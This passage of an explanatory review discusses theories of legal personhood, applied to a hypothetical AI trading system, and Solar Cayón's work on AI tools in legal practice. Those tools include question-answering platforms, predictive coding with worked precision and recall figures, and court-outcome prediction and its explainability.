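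The argument is strongest on standing and less secure on property. All current legal persons can own things, but this does not prove that a legal person must be able to. Kurki imagines animals with fundamental protections and some standing but no property. Courts in Argentina and Ecuador have recognised apes and monkeys as *sujetos de derecho*, or subjects of law, with a status somewhat like this. Hermansson doubts that these animals are legal persons, partly because the courts did not use the usual Spanish terms for a legal person. This is a weak reason if civil-law systems treat "subject" and "person" as synonyms.

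The core also leaves some borderline cases. Hermansson says that slaves and unregistered companies had the core's legal positions only to a limited extent, if at all, and were therefore not persons. But then someone has to decide how much of the core is enough. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who may own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may kill. If she can also go to court over her property, she has the whole core and is a legal person on Hermansson's account. Kurki thinks calling her one would be at least somewhat strange, though Hermansson could reply that she is a legal person whom the law treats appallingly.

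### The choice of starting beliefs

Fasel accepts Kurki's five extensional beliefs for the sake of argument, but Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021) do not accept them in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*. They argue that choosing these beliefs is less value-neutral than Kurki claims, and that a theorist need not treat a grossly immoral belief, such as the belief that slaves were not legal persons, as a reference point just because it was once widely accepted. They also think that showing a clear gap between right-holders and legal persons requires contestable values and interpretations of the law.

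One answer is that Kurki is describing how past legal systems classified slaves, not endorsing it. His argument against the Orthodox View would also survive without the example of slaves, as long as animals and foetuses held rights. But animal rights lawyers contest the status of animals, and a campaigner who thinks animals are already persons has no reason to accept a test that assumes they are not. The objection therefore weakens Kurki's claim to have refuted the Orthodox View from neutral premises. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu say that it does not affect his analysis of the separate incidents.

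Naffine (2021), in *Hidden presuppositions and the problem of paradigm persons*, finds the book innovative in several ways but orthodox in that its analysis of the person "tends to assume a male subject". This matters especially for a cluster theory, because the theorist builds the cluster from typical cases. If the typical person is a man, the cluster could omit legal positions that matter mainly to women. Pregnancy is one area to check, since the legal status of a foetus affects the pregnant woman's control over her body. Kurki's 2023 book uses two female characters, Mari and Solveig, as its standard examples but keeps the same list of incidents.

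### An AI that can trade but has no protection against deletion

None of these authors gives the following example, and the verdicts on it are inferred from their theories. Suppose a statute allows an AI trading system to own assets, make contracts in its own name, and sue and be sued over them. It pays for any breach out of its own assets. Its operator cannot withdraw those assets but may delete the system at any time, and no one wrongs the system by deleting it. If it is deleted, its assets go first to its creditors and then to charity. The system's position is roughly the reverse of that of the Basel primates, who would have had fundamental rights but no status in private law.

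| View | Is the AI a legal person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox View | Yes | It holds rights and bears duties |
| Bundle Theory | To a limited extent, mainly in commerce | It has the commercial incidents but no fundamental protections |
| Fundamental Rights View | Probably not | It has ordinary statutory rights, and nothing protects its existence |
| Pluralist view | In contract and property law, but not in fundamental rights law | Each field can have its own kind of person |
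| Hermansson's dual structure | Yes | It has the core, and protection against deletion is optional |

Under the Bundle Theory, whether the AI counts as a legal person depends partly on whether it is sentient. Companies are standard legal persons, even though their owners can usually wind them up without wronging them. An AI that has no feelings, and for which nothing is good or bad, resembles a company, but a sentient AI resembles Solveig, and calling it a legal person without qualification would be as odd as in her case. If the operator could withdraw the assets, Kurki would probably regard the system as an extension of the operator.

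The answer is different under the Fundamental Rights View if the constitution protects the AI's property as it protects a company's. Fasel counts corporations as persons because they have fundamental rights, so he would have to count the AI as one too. It would be a person because of its fundamental right to its money, even though anyone could still delete it.

The classification makes no difference in an ordinary commercial dispute, where a supplier can sue the AI for an unpaid bill because the statute allows it. The classification could matter if the legislature later passed a law stating only that no AI system is a legal person. On the Orthodox View or Hermansson's account, a court could conclude that the AI had lost its capacity to own property and make contracts, leaving its creditors in difficulty. On the Fundamental Rights View, the same law could leave those capacities intact and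 merely confirm that the AI has no fundamental rights.

Legislators can avoid the problem by listing the legal positions they mean to grant or deny. They can use Kurki's incidents as a checklist even if they reject his theory. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, uses the Bundle Theory to examine one such approach, a proposal to give AI systems the "partial legal capacity" known from German civil law.

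## Artificial intelligence in legal reasoning

The personhood papers are about how the law should classify artificial agents. José Ignacio Solar Cayón's *La inteligencia artificial jurídica* (2020), a Spanish-language paper in issue 41 of Revus, is about how the use of AI affects legal work. He distinguishes this subject from the law that governs AI and its risks, which he describes as just emerging.

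According to the paper, machine learning, large collections of data and software that processes ordinary language can now automate tasks that only expert lawyers could do before. The main difficulty is the peculiar nature of legal reasoning. Solar Cayón considers what three kinds of tool add to a lawyer's methods: platforms that search for answers to legal questions; predictive coding, which sorts documents by relevance; and predictive analysis of how courts will decide. He describes these tools as they were in 2020 and returned to them in two later articles.

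### Why legal reasoning is hard to automate

In a simple account of legal reasoning, a judge finds that the facts fall under a general rule and deduces the result. Enlightenment jurists promoted this automaton judge as an ideal. If judges worked this way, a computer could replace them.

Solar Cayón (2021), in *Reflexiones sobre la aplicación de la inteligencia artificial*, sets out why sceptics think artificial intelligence could not reason as judges do. The words of a statute may have several reasonable meanings, there may be no rule for the case, or the judge may have to weigh two conflicting legal principles. In such cases logic allows more than one answer, so the judge has to make a value judgment, which the sceptics say takes moral conscience, social experience, common sense and empathy.

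Solar Cayón agrees that the AI he describes does not reason like this. But he thinks the sceptics often wrongly assume that a machine must copy human thought to do a lawyer's task. His example is contract review software, which can identify the type of contract, extract the main terms and flag unusual clauses. He says it does this without understanding any of it, yet more efficiently and precisely than an expert lawyer.

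The example shows that a task may require understanding when a person does it but not when a machine does. The example is less helpful for the sceptics' hardest cases. Lawyers can usually agree on whether a contract contains an unusual clause, so developers can check the software's answers. But when two principles conflict, lawyers often disagree about the right result, so developers have no agreed answer to train or test a system on.

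### Hand-written rules and learning from data

The legal expert systems of the 1980s applied rules that a specialist had written in advance. In a hypothetical system for rental deposit disputes, the user states whether the tenancy has ended, whether the tenant has returned the keys and whether thirty days have passed. If every answer is yes, the system reports that the landlord must return the deposit, and anyone can trace this result back to the rules.

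If the law also lets the landlord deduct the cost of damage beyond "reasonable wear", the specialist must decide in advance whether each kind of damage, such as a faded carpet, counts. Otherwise the program has to ask the user, who then does the legal reasoning. Solar Cayón says early attempts to automate judging failed because programmers could not put the meaning of legal norms into a formal language. Systems with hand-written rules still work in narrow, well-defined areas of law, but it is hard to write rules for every situation.

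A system that learns from data needs examples instead. Developers could give it thousands of past deposit disputes with their outcomes, and it would look for patterns that link the facts of a dispute to its outcome. It might learn that landlords rarely win disputes about carpets more than ten years old, although nobody wrote such a rule.

The disadvantage is that its results are hard to explain. The most powerful of these systems use deep learning, in which many layers of a neural network weigh hundreds or thousands of indicators at once. Solar Cayón calls them black boxes, because not even their programmers can say how much each factor contributed to a result.

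### Systems that answer legal questions

Electronic legal databases date from the 1970s; Lexis opened in the United States in 1973. Users searched them by keyword. Solar Cayón (2024), in *La inteligencia artificial jurídica como herramienta para promover el acceso al Derecho*, describes two faults in this method. A search for "home" misses a judgment that only mentions a "dwelling", and it returns judgments in which "home" has another meaning or comes up in passing. Later search tools could recognise related meanings and learn from which results a user kept or discarded, but the lawyer still had to read the documents and work out the answer.

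Question-answering platforms go further. The user types in a legal question in ordinary language, together with the facts of the case. The platform then works through several steps:

1. It searches databases and other digital sources for relevant legal material.
2. It generates several possible answers.
3. It looks for arguments and evidence in support of each answer separately.
4. It scores the support and ranks the answers by how likely they are to be correct.
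5. It writes a memorandum defending the top answer, with links to the statutes and precedents.

Solar Cayón reports a test of one such platform, Alexsei, against a Canadian lawyer who specialised in inheritance. Both were asked whether twenty years of living rent-free in a sister's house counted as support under the succession statute and, if so, how much the survivor could claim from the estate. They gave substantially the same answer, though Alexsei cited one more relevant precedent. The lawyer took four hours, while Alexsei's user took half an hour to enter the questions and review the memorandum.

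A single problem is far too little evidence for his conclusion that these platforms, once properly trained, are as efficient as any legal professional. It shows that Alexsei could save a lawyer several hours on a question of this type, but not how often it would get such questions wrong. A platform can miss the decisive precedent in its first search, and every later step then relies on incomplete material. Its highest-ranked answer may also be only the best of a poor set.

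The platforms were also expensive, because expert lawyers had to train them for each area of law. Two large firms, Dentons and BakerHostetler, had used them since 2016, mainly for insolvency.

Large language models, which generate text after training on huge quantities of it, have changed this part of Solar Cayón's account the most. By 2024 he was writing about GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Without special legal training, it could extract the rules from a body of law, apply them to a case and draft a contract. He expected even the smallest law firms to benefit, and some firms were already adapting the model to their own fields. Because it made mistakes, he advised lawyers to treat its work as a first approximation.

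One of these mistakes is specific to systems that generate text. A language model can produce a citation without looking anything up, so the citation may be correctly formatted but refer to no real case. The New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to write a ten-page filing in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, and some of the precedents in it did not exist. He admitted that he had not checked it. In 2023 the court fined him and a colleague $5,000, so responsibility stayed with the people who had used the tool. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, and the case does not show how often newer models invent precedents.

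### Sorting documents by relevance

The second kind of tool, translated as "predictive codification" in the English abstract of the Revus paper, is usually called predictive coding. "Coding" here means labelling documents as relevant or irrelevant to a case, and has nothing to do with legal codes. In American litigation, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to go through.

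Lawyers start by reading a sample of the documents and labelling each one. An algorithm learns which words and other features distinguish the relevant documents from the rest, then scores every unread document. The lawyers check some of the results, and the algorithm learns from their corrections. Eventually they choose a cut-off score and review only the documents above it.

The result depends heavily on the first labels. If the lawyers misunderstand what the case is about, the algorithm will reproduce their errors across the whole collection. It can also miss a document unlike anything in the sample, such as an email in which two managers discuss a bribe in code. If one side changes its legal argument halfway through the case, different documents become relevant and the lawyers have to redo some of the labelling.

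Two measures show how well the sorting has worked. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system has flagged. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 emails, of which 500 are relevant, and its lawyers try two cut-offs.

| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Emails flagged | 800 | 1,900 |
| Relevant emails among them | 400 | 475 |
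| Precision | 400 ÷ 800 = 50% | 475 ÷ 1,900 = 25% |
| Recall | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 475 ÷ 500 = 95% |

The loose cut-off finds 75 more relevant emails, but the lawyers have to read another 1,100 to get them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the case. The overall share of correct decisions would be misleading here, because a system that flagged nothing would classify 9,500 of the 10,000 emails correctly.

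In a real case, nobody knows that 500 emails are relevant, so the lawyers have to estimate recall. With the strict cut-off, 9,200 emails remain unflagged, and 100 of them are relevant. If the lawyers read a random sample of 460 unflagged emails, one in twenty, they can expect to find about five relevant ones, which suggests the system has missed about 100. Because the estimate rests on so few relevant emails, the true number could easily be half or double that.

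Predictive coding requires lawyers to choose an error rate, which they may have to defend to the other side. When lawyers read every document themselves, they decide what is relevant one document at a time and don't have to say how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Predicting what a court will decide

Lawyers have always made predictions, because clients want to know what will happen if they sue. Predictive analysis bases its forecasts on a large number of past judgments, any public court files, and information about the judges, lawyers and parties. Machine learning finds correlations between features of the cases and their outcomes and builds a statistical model from them. Some models use formal features, such as the type of case and the court. Others add the judge's past behaviour, the wording of the legal arguments or the network of citations between precedents.

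The model's output is a probability, for example a 70% chance that a claim will succeed before a particular court. If the forecasts are sound, about seven in ten claims given that figure should succeed, so one defeat does not prove the model wrong. A lawyer can use the figure to decide whether to settle, or which arguments to put to which judges. Some Chinese courts, especially in Beijing, offer a similar service to the public. A visitor fills in a questionnaire at a terminal, which reports on the applicable law, similar cases, the risk of losing and the likely costs, and can also draft the claim.

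Solar Cayón thinks such forecasts are especially useful where the legal criteria are stable and clear. A new statute or a ruling from a higher court can make the old patterns worthless. The data may also be unrepresentative, because many disputes settle without a judgment. In 2018, a Council of Europe commission called for more research before anyone considered using tools that predict outcomes or profile judges in the justice system.

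Predictive analysis fits a long-standing theory of law. The American legal realist Jerome Frank held that the law on a given situation is either an actual past decision or a guess about a future one. This reasonably describes what a client wants to know, but it is much less helpful to a judge, who has to decide what the law requires and cannot find out by forecasting the decision. If judges did follow the forecasts, later models would be trained on judgments that earlier models had influenced, and an early mistake could become established practice.

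### Giving reasons for a judgment

Courts must give legally acceptable reasons for their decisions. A system with hand-written rules can meet this requirement by listing the rules it applied, but a deep-learning system cannot explain its result in this way.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected before the Wisconsin Supreme Court to the use of software that estimated his risk of reoffending. He could not examine the source code because the company that owned it kept it as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores on certain conditions, chiefly that a score never binds the judge and is never the deciding factor. Solar Cayón takes a stricter view of pretrial detention. He finds it indefensible to justify detaining someone by a prediction when nobody can tell how much weight each factor had.

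But he allows that opaque systems could support a legal decision. Human judges are asked to give legal reasons that justify a decision, not to explain what caused them to reach it. A system could likewise reach a result by opaque means and then find statutes and precedents that support it, as Alexsei does. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh similarly proposes judging the result rather than the method. If human judges find a system's arguments the most persuasive, its decision could be acceptable.

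This is convincing for a research memorandum, because the lawyer who reads it can check the argument and look for a better one. It is less convincing for a judgment. In a hard case there are respectable arguments on both sides, so a system that favours one party for a bad reason will probably still find good ones to cite. A prejudiced human judge can do the same, but with software an auditor can rerun the case and change only the claimant's nationality. If the outcome changes, the reasons in the judgment do not explain it, however persuasive they are.
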